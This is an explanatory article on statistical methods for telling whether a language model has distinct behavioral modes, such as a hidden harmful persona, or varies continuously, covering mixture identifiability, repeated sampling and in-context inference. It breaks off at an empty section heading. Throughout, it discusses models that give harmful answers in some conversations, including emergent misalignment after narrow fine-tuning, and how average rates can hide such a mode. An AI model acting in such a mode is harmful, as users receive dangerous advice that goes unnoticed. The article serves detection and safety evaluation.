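# Detecting Distinct Behavioral Modes in a Single Language Model

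## What it means for one model to have several behavioral modes

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the chat assistants that companies build on such models often give different answers to the same question. The differences are usually small, but sometimes they look like differences of character. An assistant may give careful advice in one conversation and hostile or dangerous advice in another that opened with identical words. The model may have several behavioral modes, meaning recurring patterns of behavior that it enters as a whole and that govern many of its answers together. But a model whose behavior varies smoothly can produce the same mix of answers, and so can a model that reacts to some detail of the question. Telling these cases apart is a statistical problem, and statisticians were working on versions of it in the 1890s.

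### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, a neural network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

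p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything that came before it, so one unlikely token near the start can change the odds for all the rest.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the token's probability as exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens. At T = 1, the model's own probabilities are unchanged. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that higher values flatten them toward uniform, while T = 0 always picks the most likely token. Temperature can greatly change how often a behavior occurs. For example, if the choice between two tokens decides whether an answer is harmful, and the harmful token has a probability of 20% at T = 1, that probability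 falls to about 6% at T = 0.5 and rises to 33% at T = 2. A measured rate of bad behavior therefore applies to a model only at a given temperature. Some providers no longer let users vary the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, for example, lists it among the settings that the model ignores.

Even at T = 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding and occasionally the chosen token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that repeated requests at T = 0 get different answers.

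The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. In pre-training, developers train the network to predict what comes next in a large collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. This produces a base model, which can continue text in the style of many different writers and characters. In post-training, developers adjust the network on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the assistant's replies more helpful and less harmful. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters learned in pre-training. If so, the model may still be able to produce the others, which is a reason to take talk of several personas seriously, although it does not show that a finished assistant switches between them.

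Separate conversations count as separate draws because, by default, nothing passes from one to the next. The *Conversation state* page of OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic documents the same default for its models. A program continues a conversation by sending the whole history again. Two conversations that start from the same prompt, on the same model with the same settings, are therefore independent samples from one distribution. If a developer turns on stored conversations or chains a request to an earlier response, the draws become linked, and an analyst who treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

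With the prompt and the network fixed, every conversation starts from the same probabilities, and (rounding aside) only the sampled tokens make conversations differ. This procedure has no step that selects a persona before the first word, so if a model enters one of several behavioral modes, early tokens must cause it to do so. An observer may not see those tokens, since reasoning models first generate text to plan the answer, and OpenAI returns that text in encrypted form.

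### Finite and continuous mixtures

The standard model of a population with hidden groups is the finite mixture:

f(x) = Σ pₖ fₖ(x), summed over k = 1, …, K

Here x is an observation, such as the harmfulness score of one answer or a list of scores for a whole conversation. Each of the K groups has its own distribution fₖ, called a component, and a weight pₖ, the probability of drawing that group. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, describes the same model as drawing a group according to the weights, then drawing x from that group's distribution. The observer sees x but not the group.

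*An Overview of Mixture Models* (Young, 2008) traces mixture modeling to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1894. The biologist Walter Weldon had measured the ratio of forehead to body length in female shore crabs and found that the histogram was lopsided. He suspected that the population was splitting in two. Pearson fitted two normal distributions (bell curves) to the data by choosing two means, two standard deviations and a weight. An observer of language models today makes much the same inference as someone who infers two kinds of crab from a lopsided histogram.

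That step needs more than a good fit. Green relays a distinction between direct uses of mixtures, where the components represent real subgroups, and indirect uses, where they are only convenient pieces for building up a curve. The formula is the same in both, and he warns that it is tempting to assign observations to groups even when the groups were only a device.

In a continuous mixture, the hidden quantity can take any value in a range:

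f(x) = ∫ f(x | θ) H(dθ)

The hidden quantity θ might be a conversation's general tendency to produce harm. The mixing distribution H describes how θ varies across conversations. When H puts all its probability on K points, the integral becomes the finite sum above. Whether the model has several modes or one trait that varies continuously therefore depends on the shape of H, which we don't observe directly.

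### Components, peaks, clusters and personas

A component is one of the distributions fₖ in the formula. A peak is a local maximum of the total curve f. Statisticians call a peak a mode, which is easy to confuse with a behavioral mode. The word also appears in "mode collapse", a loss of variety in a model's output. A cluster is a set of data points that lie close together and apart from the others. A persona is a stable, recognizable profile of traits and values that a model's answers express, as if they came from one character.

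People use these four words interchangeably because they coincide in the textbook case, where two components make two well-separated humps, each hump is a cluster, and each cluster has an obvious interpretation. But two components can easily make a single hump. A mixture of two normal components with equal weights and the same standard deviation σ has two peaks only if the means are more than 2σ apart. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) credits this result to Helguero in 1904 and gives a short proof. A normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward beyond that. If the means are less than 2σ apart, both curves bend downward at the midpoint between them, so their sum does too, and the midpoint is the top of a single peak. If the means are more than 2σ apart, both curves bend upward there, and the midpoint is the bottom of a dip.

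When two components have unequal weights, they must be further apart to produce a second peak. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (Klaassen and van Es, 2023) finds that with a 20% to 80% split, the second peak appears only at a separation of about 3σ. A persona behind a fifth of a model's answers could therefore be real and produce at most a shoulder on the histogram.

Human height is the classic case of two real groups producing a distribution with only one peak. In the US survey data that Schilling and colleagues used, the mean heights of men and women differ by 5.2 inches, but the difference would have to be about 6.1 inches for the combined distribution to have two peaks. Textbooks nonetheless use the combined heights of men and women as an example of a distribution with two peaks.

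A histogram can also show two peaks when the data come from a single group. Schilling and colleagues describe a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, with two apparent peaks, although every student is a man. They also cite a set of twelve histograms, each made from 50 draws from a single normal distribution, and about eight of them could be read as having two peaks. Rounding can add false peaks too. When students reported their own heights, a spike appeared at six feet. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers, could create similar spikes if it favored round numbers. As a rough guide, two groups in Schilling and colleagues' simulations usually produced two clear peaks when each group had at least 25 people and the means were about three standard deviations apart.

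With several scores per answer, a mixture can also have more peaks than components. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* proves that the two-standard-deviation rule carries over to more dimensions when both components have the same spread and orientation, provided the distance is adjusted for correlations and the weights fall within a certain interval. If the components differ in shape, two of them can produce three peaks. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017) gives an example in which one group is stretched horizontally and the other vertically, and the extra peak sits where they overlap.

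Clusters don't reliably match components either. Green plots a mixture of five normal components that has three peaks, yet a sample of 1,000 points from it looks like one cluster. A single group whose true shape is not normal may need several normal components to describe it, and an analyst who names each component as a persona would then count one persona as several. Whether a component is a persona depends on whether its answers are consistent with a single character, which cannot be determined from any feature of the curve f.

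### Five accounts of one 20% rate

Suppose that a model answers the same ten questions in every conversation, and that 20% of its answers are harmful. A similar pattern occurs in emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data such as insecure code. At least five explanations are consistent with the 20% rate.

The model has two separate modes (K = 2). One conversation in five falls into a harmful mode, where 92% of answers are harmful. The other four stay in an ordinary mode, where 2% are. The average rate of harmful answers is 20%.

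If harmfulness is a continuous trait, each conversation has its own rate of harm, anywhere between 0 and 1. Many conversations have a low rate and a few have a high one, with no gap in between. The beta distribution is a convenient mixing distribution for these rates. This example uses parameters 1 and 4, which give a mean of 20%.

A model can appear to have a separate harmful mode even when the harm scores of all its answers, in every conversation, come from one skewed distribution with no hidden variable. Suppose the scores start at zero, average 31 points and become exponentially rarer as they rise. If the analyst calls anything above 50 harmful, a fifth of answers qualify, but this "harmful group" is a product of the cut-off. A mixture that fits the scores well doesn't show that the group is real. Green notes that any curve on the positive numbers that never rises can be rewritten exactly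 as a continuous mixture of flat distributions. The exponential curve never rises, so a mixture formula exists for these scores whether or not anything in the model corresponds to it.

**A visible feature of the prompt.** Two of the ten questions ask for code, and the model gives a harmful answer to those two every time and never gives one to the other eight. An analyst who pools the answers without the questions will see two distinct groups. The groups are real, but a visible feature of the prompt, whether it asks for code, determines which group an answer belongs to. Statisticians handle such cases by letting the weights pₖ depend on the input.

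Under drift, every conversation starts with a 2% chance of harm on the first question, and the chance rises by four percentage points per question to 38% on the tenth. Some drift like this would be unsurprising, because each answer becomes part of the text that the model continues. A sudden change partway through a conversation would call for a statistical model in which the hidden group can change from one answer to the next.

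Picking one answer at random from each full ten-question conversation gives a 20% rate of harmful answers under every account. Whole conversations differ considerably between accounts, as shown by a calculation from the assumptions above that treats answers as independent given the conversation's mode or rate, the question, and the question's position.

| Account | No harmful answers in ten | Exactly two | Eight or more |
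|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modes | 65% | 1% | 19% |
| Continuous trait | 29% | 16% | 1.5% |
| One skewed distribution | 11% | 30% | under 0.01% |
| Feature of the prompt | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Drift | 10% | 32% | under 0.01% |

The skewed distribution and drift produce nearly the same counts, so only the order of the answers can distinguish them. Several of these accounts may well be true of a real model at once, which would make the other rows harder to tell apart too.

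When the prompt determines whether an answer is harmful, every conversation matches the average of two harmful answers in ten, but only about one in a hundred does when the model has separate modes. A safety report that gives only the average would be the same in both cases. Out of 1,000 users with one conversation each, about 350 would get at least one harmful answer under separate modes, compared with roughly 900 under drift and all 1,000 when the prompt determines the outcome. Those 350 would fare much worse, though, since more than half of them would get eight or more harmful answers.

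How an operator should respond to a harmful answer also depends on which account is correct. Suppose the first answer in a conversation is harmful. Under separate modes, the chance that the next answer is harmful rises to about 85%, so it makes sense to end the conversation and start a new one, which brings the risk back down to 20%. With the continuous trait, the chance rises only to 33%. With one skewed distribution, it stays at 20%, so restarting doesn't help and the operator has to check every answer. If the model drifts, shorter conversations would help. If requests for code trigger the harmful answers, restarting doesn't help anyone who still wants the code, and the operator would do better to screen those requests or retrain the model on them.

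## What repeated answers can reveal about hidden groups

With one answer from each conversation, the rate of harm is 20% under all five accounts, so collecting more conversations would not help tell them apart. Several answers from the same conversation can distinguish them. How many are needed depends on what the analyst assumes about the groups, and theorems dating back to the 1960s give exact numbers.

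### The definition of identifiability

A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce exactly the same distribution of data. For a finite mixture, the parameters are the number of groups K, their weights, and the values that describe each group, such as a mean and a standard deviation. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, ask whether someone who knew the distribution of the observations exactly, as if from unlimited data, could recover the parameters. If two settings fit that distribution equally well, no estimation method can distinguish between them.

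Taken literally, the definition makes no mixture of two or more groups identifiable, because the groups can be renumbered without changing the curve. If the harmful group is 1 and the ordinary group is 2, swapping the numbers gives the same curve. K groups can be numbered in K! ways, which is 2 for two groups and 120 for five. Statisticians disregard this ambiguity because the numbering is arbitrary, and speak of identifiability up to relabeling. It still causes trouble in software that averages many simulated solutions, since group 1 in one solution may be group 2 in the next. Young notes that a mixture can also be trivially rewritten by adding a group with zero weight or by splitting a group into two with identical distributions. The definition rules these out by requiring every group to have a positive weight and a distinct distribution.

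### Families that pass and families that fail

Suppose each conversation yields one harm score, and the analyst assumes that scores within each group are normally distributed. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that finite mixtures of normal distributions are identifiable. An exact histogram of the scores would therefore determine the number of normal components and their weights, means and standard deviations, even where two components merge into one peak. Teicher also proved that finite mixtures of gamma distributions, a family of skewed curves on the positive numbers, are identifiable.

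Yakowitz and Spragins found the general condition in 1968. Suppose two different mixtures trace the same curve. Subtract one from the other, and the result is a sum of components, some with positive and some with negative coefficients, that equals zero everywhere. A family that allows such a sum is linearly dependent. The argument also runs backwards: take any such sum, move the negative terms to the other side of the equals sign, rescale both sides, and the result is two different mixtures with the same curve. Finite mixtures from a family are therefore identifiable exactly when its members are linearly independent:

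λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x) = 0 for almost every x only if every λ is zero

This must hold for every finite choice of distinct members f₁, …, fₘ. *Identifiability of Mixtures* (Tallis and Chesson, 1982) proves a version of the equivalence and connects it to Teicher's earlier condition. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane, 2026) builds on the criterion to find hidden regimes in time series, and lists the normal, gamma and Laplace distributions among those that meet the paper's requirements.

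Different normal curves are linearly independent because their tails shrink at different rates. If a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere, the curve with the largest standard deviation (or, in a tie, the largest mean) must have a weight of zero, because far enough to the right it is too large for the others to cancel. The same reasoning applies to each remaining curve in turn, so all the weights are zero.

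If each group's scores are uniformly distributed, the combined scores may not reveal how many groups there are. For example, a model whose harm scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 may have one group, or two equally common groups with scores spread evenly from 0 to 50 and from 50 to 100. Both produce the same flat histogram. *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures* (Yakowitz, 1969) lists the uniform and binomial families as ones where different mixtures can produce the same distribution. It lists the Poisson family, a standard model for counts with no upper limit, as one where they cannot. *Identifiability of Mixtures* (Teicher, 1961) shows that this uniqueness holds for both finite and continuous mixtures in every one-parameter family where the sum of two independent members is also a member, which includes the Poisson family.

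These results depend on the assumed shape of the components. If components can take any form, an analyst can split any histogram at any point and call the two pieces groups. A language model's harm scores may not be normally distributed within a mode, so a unique solution to the normal mixture is only as reliable as the assumption that they are.

### Yes/no answers

The simplest record of an answer is whether it was harmful. If we have one such record per conversation, and a conversation in group k gives a harmful answer with probability θₖ, then the overall chance of a harmful answer is p₁θ₁ + … + p_Kθ_K. We can estimate only this overall rate from the data, so we can't distinguish between groupings that produce the same rate. For example, a 20% rate fits one group at 20%, an even mix of groups at 10% and 30%, or a model that is always harmful in one conversation out of five and never in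 the rest. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) describes the same problem in a standard regression model for yes/no outcomes and suggests grouping the observations as one solution.

For language models the natural unit for grouping is the conversation. Suppose each conversation contains n answers, and each is harmful with the same probability θ, which varies between conversations according to the mixing distribution H. Suppose also that conditional independence holds: once θ is known, one answer tells nothing more about another. (Real conversations may well violate this, because the model reads its earlier answers.) The chance of exactly k harmful answers is then

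P(k) = C(n, k) ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ H(dθ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Multiplying out the integrand leaves only powers of θ up to θⁿ. The data therefore depend on H only through its first n moments, which are the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θⁿ. These have a concrete meaning here, since the third moment, for example, is the chance that three answers from one conversation are all harmful. As Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, point out, two mixing distributions that share their first n moments produce the same data however many conversations the analyst collects.

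*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) uses a counting argument to find a lower limit on the number of answers needed for K groups. With n answers, the possible totals run from 0 to n. The frequencies of these n + 1 totals must sum to 1, so only n of them are free. The mixture has K rates and K − 1 free weights, or 2K − 1 unknowns. So n must be at least 2K − 1, which is three answers for two groups and five for three. Teicher proved that 2K − 1 answers are also enough.

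Any two mixtures of K groups that agree on the first 2K − 1 moments must be the same mixture. Together they involve at most 2K different rates, so for any one of those rates, some polynomial of degree 2K − 1 or less equals 1 at that rate and 0 at all the others. The average of that polynomial over a mixture is the weight the mixture puts on the chosen rate. Since the shared moments determine this average, both mixtures put the same weight on every rate.

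With only two answers per conversation, different combinations of groups can fit the same data, though the differences between them are sometimes small. In the earlier comparison, the model with two separate modes had a 92% rate of harm in 20% of conversations and a 2% rate in the rest. If we drew two answers from each conversation, both would be harmful 17% of the time, exactly one 6% of the time, and neither 77% of the time. The same percentages would arise if 17% of conversations had a 100% rate of harm and the rest had a 3.8% rate, or if 24% had an 85% rate and the rest had a rate of zero. Collecting more conversations would not narrow this range, but all of these solutions describe much the same model. The range is much wider when the groups' rates are closer together.

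### Answers of any kind

Labeling an answer only as harmful or harmless discards most of what it contains. In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved that the same number of samples is enough for observations of any kind, including scores and whole texts. If each conversation supplies 2K − 1 independent samples from one component, the exact distribution of the data identifies any K distinct components, whatever their shape. They also showed that this number can't be lowered in general, because for every K some mixture remains ambiguous with 2K − 2 samples.

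In the uniform example, drawing two scores from each conversation distinguishes one group from two, even though single scores have the same distribution in both cases. If a single group has scores from 0 to 100, half of the pairs will have one score below 50 and one above, but no pair will if one group scores below 50 and the other above. The proof generalizes this by showing that any 2K different distributions become linearly independent when each is replaced by the joint distribution of 2K − 1 independent draws from it. Two rival mixtures of K groups have at most 2K components between them, so with that many draws the condition of Yakowitz and Spragins always holds.

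Vandermeulen and Scott assume that all the samples in a conversation come from the same distribution, which isn't true of a questionnaire with different questions. Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018), in *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures*, showed that 2K − 1 yes/no questions still suffice in that case, provided every group has a different rate of "yes" answers on each question. Questions that all groups answer alike don't count toward the total. A fifty-item safety questionnaire could therefore contain fewer than the three useful questions needed to distinguish two supposed personas, if they differ on only two topics.

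Asking different questions also provides more information, because the analyst can use the pattern of answers as well as the total. Five interchangeable yes/no answers supply 5 free numbers, while five different questions have 32 possible answer patterns and supply 31. The moments then include mixed ones, such as the average product of the rates on questions 1 and 3. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) proves, for estimating population size from repeated counts, that patterns of this sort depend on the mixing distribution only through its mixed moments. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 different yes/no questions are enough except in a set of special cases with zero probability, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

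| Number of groups | Interchangeable yes/no answers needed | Different yes/no questions that suffice, special cases aside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 |

The special cases can matter in practice even though they have zero probability, because they include groups that behave identically on most of the questions. Tahmasebi and colleagues note that this is normal in genetics, and it may be normal for personas too. Counting unknowns is also not a reliable way to check whether the data determine the groups. Allman and colleagues recall an example from the statistician Leo Goodman with three groups and four yes/no questions. The 15 free frequencies outnumber the 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many settings of the unknowns fit the same data.

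Their best-known result covers three measurements per conversation that are conditionally independent given the group. If the groups' distributions on each measurement are linearly independent, the three measurements identify the weights and all the components for any known K. Two measurements are not enough, even for two groups. Yes/no questions can meet the linear independence condition for at most two groups, but finer scales can distinguish more. Three questions that a judge model scores from 1 to 5 would be enough for up to six groups, except in special cases. Each measurement can also be a block of several answers, which may depend on one another in any way.

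### A continuous trait that passes for two groups

All these theorems compare one finite mixture with another. Vandermeulen and Scott's definition, for instance, concerns only whether another mixture with K or fewer groups fits the data, and Allman and colleagues assume K is known. An analyst who wants to know whether there are groups at all needs a different comparison.

If the beta distribution for the continuous trait in the earlier comparison instead has parameters 0.6 and 2.4, the average rate of harm is still 20%, and the first three moments are 0.2, 0.08 and 0.0416.

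A mixture of two groups can have the same three moments as the beta distribution. The groups' rates are the solutions of θ² − 0.64θ + 0.048 = 0, which are 0.087 and 0.553, and the weights that give the right average are about 76% and 24%. With three answers per conversation, the mixture and the beta distribution both predict that 59.8% of conversations contain no harmful answer, 24.5% contain one, 11.5% contain two and 4.2% contain three. The predictions match exactly, so collecting more three-answer conversations could not distinguish the two. An analyst who fitted two groups would conclude that about a quarter of conversations enter a mode in which more than half of the answers are harmful, although the model has no such mode. The theorem on 2K − 1 answers does not prevent this error, because it guarantees only that the solution is unique among mixtures of two groups.

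With only two answers per conversation, the fit would not even be unique. The "harmful group" could be anything from 6% of conversations, with every answer harmful, to 50% of conversations, with 40% of answers harmful.

Any mixing distribution that is not a single point, including this beta distribution, has the same first three moments as some mixture of exactly two groups. Five answers per conversation would rule out the two-group mixture above, but a three-group mixture would then match perfectly, with 57% of conversations at a rate of 0.048, 36% at 0.337 and 7% at 0.729. The number of groups needed for a perfect fit grows with the number of answers per conversation, and is not evidence about the model that produced the answers.

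A fourth answer gives the first sign of trouble for two groups. The fourth moment is 0.0250 for the beta distribution and 0.0228 for the two-group mixture, so the predictions finally differ, though not by much:

| Harmful answers out of four | Continuous trait | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 53.6% |
| One | 23.9% | 24.8% |
| Two | 13.1% | 11.8% |
| Three | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Four | 2.5% | 2.3% |

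An analyst would need about 2,650 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming both candidates were fully specified in advance. If the analyst has to estimate the two groups' rates and weights from the same data, the number rises to about 3,300.

Twenty answers per conversation make the contrast plain.

| Harmful answers out of twenty | Continuous trait | Two groups |
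|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 12% |
| 1 to 4 | 40% | 62% |
| 5 to 7 | 15% | 3% |
| 8 to 15 | 18% | 22% |
| 16 or more | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The two-group mixture has one peak at 1 harmful answer, another at 11, and a deep dip around 6. Under the continuous trait, the frequencies fall steadily as the number of harmful answers rises from zero. A few dozen conversations would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

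If there are exactly two groups, four answers per conversation are enough in principle to rule out every alternative, including continuous distributions. Let θ be a conversation's rate, and let a and b be the rates of the two groups. The quantity (θ − a)²(θ − b)² is zero when θ equals a or b and positive otherwise. Its average depends only on the first four moments of θ, which can be estimated from four answers per conversation. If the average is exactly zero, every conversation must have one of the two rates. The same argument works for K groups with 2K answers, one more than the theorems require. In practice, nobody observes an average of exactly zero, and a continuous distribution with narrow enough humps around a and b can bring it arbitrarily close.

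Finding a hidden variable is not by itself evidence of groups either. By de Finetti's theorem, if the order of an infinite sequence of answers doesn't affect its probability, the answers behave as if they were independent given some hidden quantity. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) points out that this quantity need not be discrete.

### Groups that lie close together

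Identifiability is a property of exact distributions, but an analyst has only a sample. When groups lie close together, detecting them can take a very large sample. Suppose two equally common groups have rates of harm that average 20%, and the analyst collects three answers per conversation. If the groups' rates are 10% and 30%, about 700 conversations give an 80% chance of detecting that conversations differ at all. At 15% and 25% it takes about 11,000, and at 17.5% and 22.5% about 170,000. Halving the gap multiplies the requirement by roughly sixteen. Collecting ten answers per conversation instead of three cuts the 11,000 to under 1,000, so lengthening conversations is much more efficient than adding short ones. These figures are only for detecting that some variation exists, and showing that it takes the form of two groups requires more data.

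The sample sizes in published guarantees also grow steeply as the groups' rates get closer. *Algebraic and Analytic Approaches for Parameter Learning in Mixture Models* (2020) proves that, for equally common groups whose rates are multiples of some spacing ε, a sample of order K²(n/ε)^(8/√ε) is enough to determine the moments needed to recover those rates. The exponent is 16 when ε is 0.25 and 40 when it is 0.04. This is an upper bound, so smaller samples may be enough, but the guarantee is little help in separating similar personas.

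Judge models provide a real test in which two hidden groups are known to exist. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models decide whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 responses ten times under each of three prompts. The researchers then tested how well a mixture model could recover human labels of which responses agreed, using only the repeated judgments. Recovery depended almost entirely on the gap between how often a judge accepted correct responses and how often it accepted incorrect ones. Across 42 settings, the rank correlation between this gap and recovery was 0.96. Under one prompt, the smallest judge had a gap of only about 9 percentage points on the easier set of questions, because it also accepted 79% of the incorrect responses.

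Zhang and Martinez also found that some incorrect responses fooled a judge far more often than others, so they gave each group a beta distribution of rates instead of a single rate, with one extra parameter for the amount of spread. Identifying two groups then takes five answers instead of three, for almost all parameter values. With four, some data fit two different solutions equally well. The rate of harm would probably also vary between conversations in a language model's harmful mode, since nothing suggests that it would be the same in all of them. Three answers per conversation should therefore be treated as the minimum under ideal conditions.

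The remaining option, which assumes no form for the mixing distribution, is to ask so many questions in each conversation that its observed share of harmful answers is close to its true rate. Ye and Bickel show that the gap between the cumulative curves of the observed shares and the true rates, averaged over the range from 0 to 1, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of answers per conversation. Quadrupling the number of answers therefore halves the bound on the error. They were working on a genetics method in which each gene went through 10,000 trials at little cost. A conversation with 10,000 questions is hardly practical, and the model's earlier answers would probably be shaping its later ones long before that point.

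## How earlier answers in a conversation shape later ones

The results on 2K − 1 answers assume conditional independence, but in an ordinary conversation each answer depends on the ones before it. If two answers in a row are harmful, a persona present from the start may have produced both. Or the second may be harmful only because the first was, since a network trained to continue text tends to follow harmful text with more harmful text.

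Seeing its earlier answers can make a model's later answers much more consistent with them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of logically related future events. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than to score at least 90%. When each question had its own conversation, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions shared a conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The shared conversations alone would suggest that these models have a settled set of beliefs, but the separate conversations don't support that conclusion. A persona inferred from one long conversation could likewise be a product of the visible history.

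### De Finetti's theorem and the urn

Suppose the probability of a run of answers depends only on how many are harmful and not on their order. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930 that for any endless exchangeable sequence of yes/no answers, there is a mixing distribution H such that

P(a particular sequence with h harmful answers out of n) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ H(dθ)

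The answers are distributed as if someone had first drawn a rate of harm θ from H and then answered every question independently at that rate. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives a version that covers observations of any kind.

It is tempting to read this as a proof that correlated answers come from a persona with its own rate θ. But the theorem says only "as if", and an urn shows how much hangs on those words. The urn holds 3 red balls and 12 white ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with five more of the same color, and repeats. If red stands for a harmful answer, the chance of harm after h harmful answers out of n is

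(3 + 5h) / (15 + 5n) = (0.6 + h) / (3 + n)

The first answer is harmful with probability 20%. A harmful first answer raises the probability that the second is harmful to 40%, and a harmless one lowers it to 15%. The order of the answers doesn't affect a sequence's probability. A harmful answer followed by a harmless one has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, and a harmless answer followed by a harmful one has probability 0.8 × 0.15 = 12%. The same holds for longer sequences, because when each answer's probability is written as a fraction, reordering the answers only reorders the factors in the numerators.

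The urn is therefore exchangeable, and its mixing distribution is the beta distribution with parameters 0.6 and 2.4, which is the continuous trait from the previous section. The urn gives exactly the same probabilities as that trait for any number of answers, including those in the twenty-answer table. For example, the probability of three harmful answers in a row is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.0416, which equals the third moment given in that section.

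Yet every urn starts with the same 15 balls, so nothing distinguishes in advance the urns that will turn mostly red from those that will turn mostly white. If the draws go on forever, the share of red balls in each urn settles at some limit, and across many urns these limits follow the beta distribution. The θ in the theorem is this limit. It results from chance in the early draws and does not exist before them. After ten draws, the urns already look like distinct types. An urn that has produced eight harmful answers has a 66% chance of producing another on the next draw, while one that has produced none has less than a 5% chance of producing one.

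At the start of every conversation, a language model is in the same position as the urn. No amount of data on the answers alone can distinguish an urn, where each draw changes the odds of later ones, from a trait drawn in advance, because any given conversation is equally likely under both.

The theorem doesn't cover drift, where order matters. In the earlier example of drift, where the chance of harm was 2% on the first question and 6% on the second, "harmful, harmless" has a probability of 1.9% and the reverse has 5.9%. Comparing such pairs is a quick check to run before attributing a pattern to a hidden rate. The theorem can also fail for short sequences. If a model gave exactly one harmful answer in every pair, in random position, the order within a pair would not matter, but no hidden rate could produce the pattern, because a hidden rate can make answers agree more often than chance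 but not less often.

### Inferring a persona from the text so far

Language models may behave like the urn for a systematic reason. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) try to explain why a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word, although nobody trained it to learn from examples.

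They imagine that each training document arose in two steps. Nature draws a hidden concept, such as "biography in the style of an encyclopedia", and then generates the text from that concept. A network that predicts such documents well must work out the concept from the words so far. Its prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

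Each new example multiplies the odds of one concept over another by how much better the first predicts that example. The prompt's odd format introduces some error, since a list of names and nationalities does not read like a biography. If the right concept's advantage per example over every rival outweighs this error, the rivals' weights shrink toward zero as examples accumulate, and the model in effect selects the right concept. When the concepts form a continuum, some rivals are always too close to meet this condition, although predictions still improve as the examples get longer. Xie and colleagues proved these results for a model that fits its training distribution perfectly. They also trained small networks on artificial documents and found that this kind of learning depended on the hidden concepts.

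The concept can be a persona. Suppose, as in the two-mode example, that a model learned from two kinds of author, with one in five authors giving harmful answers 92% of the time and the rest 2% of the time. If the model's first answer is harmful, the probability of the harmful kind of author is 92% by Bayes' theorem, and the chance of another harmful answer rises from 20% to about 85%. After a harmless first answer, it falls to about 4%. A model that picks a mode before it starts would have exactly the same probabilities. The modes are real in this case, and the conversation enters one of them through the model's first answer.

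The urn's formula also follows from Bayes' theorem, as the best prediction for someone who believes the rate of harm comes from the beta distribution above. So a model that infers personas from context can produce two modes or a smooth spread, depending on what it learned. The shape of H therefore remains an open question, whatever produces the correlation.

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, studied small transformers (the type of network behind language models) for which this account is close to exact. They trained the transformers on sequences whose hidden rates came from a known distribution. They then had a network generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens with no prompt, and recovered that distribution from how often each token occurred in each sequence. Every sequence started from the same state, as every urn does, and the network's own sampling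 recreated the distribution.

### Tests on real models

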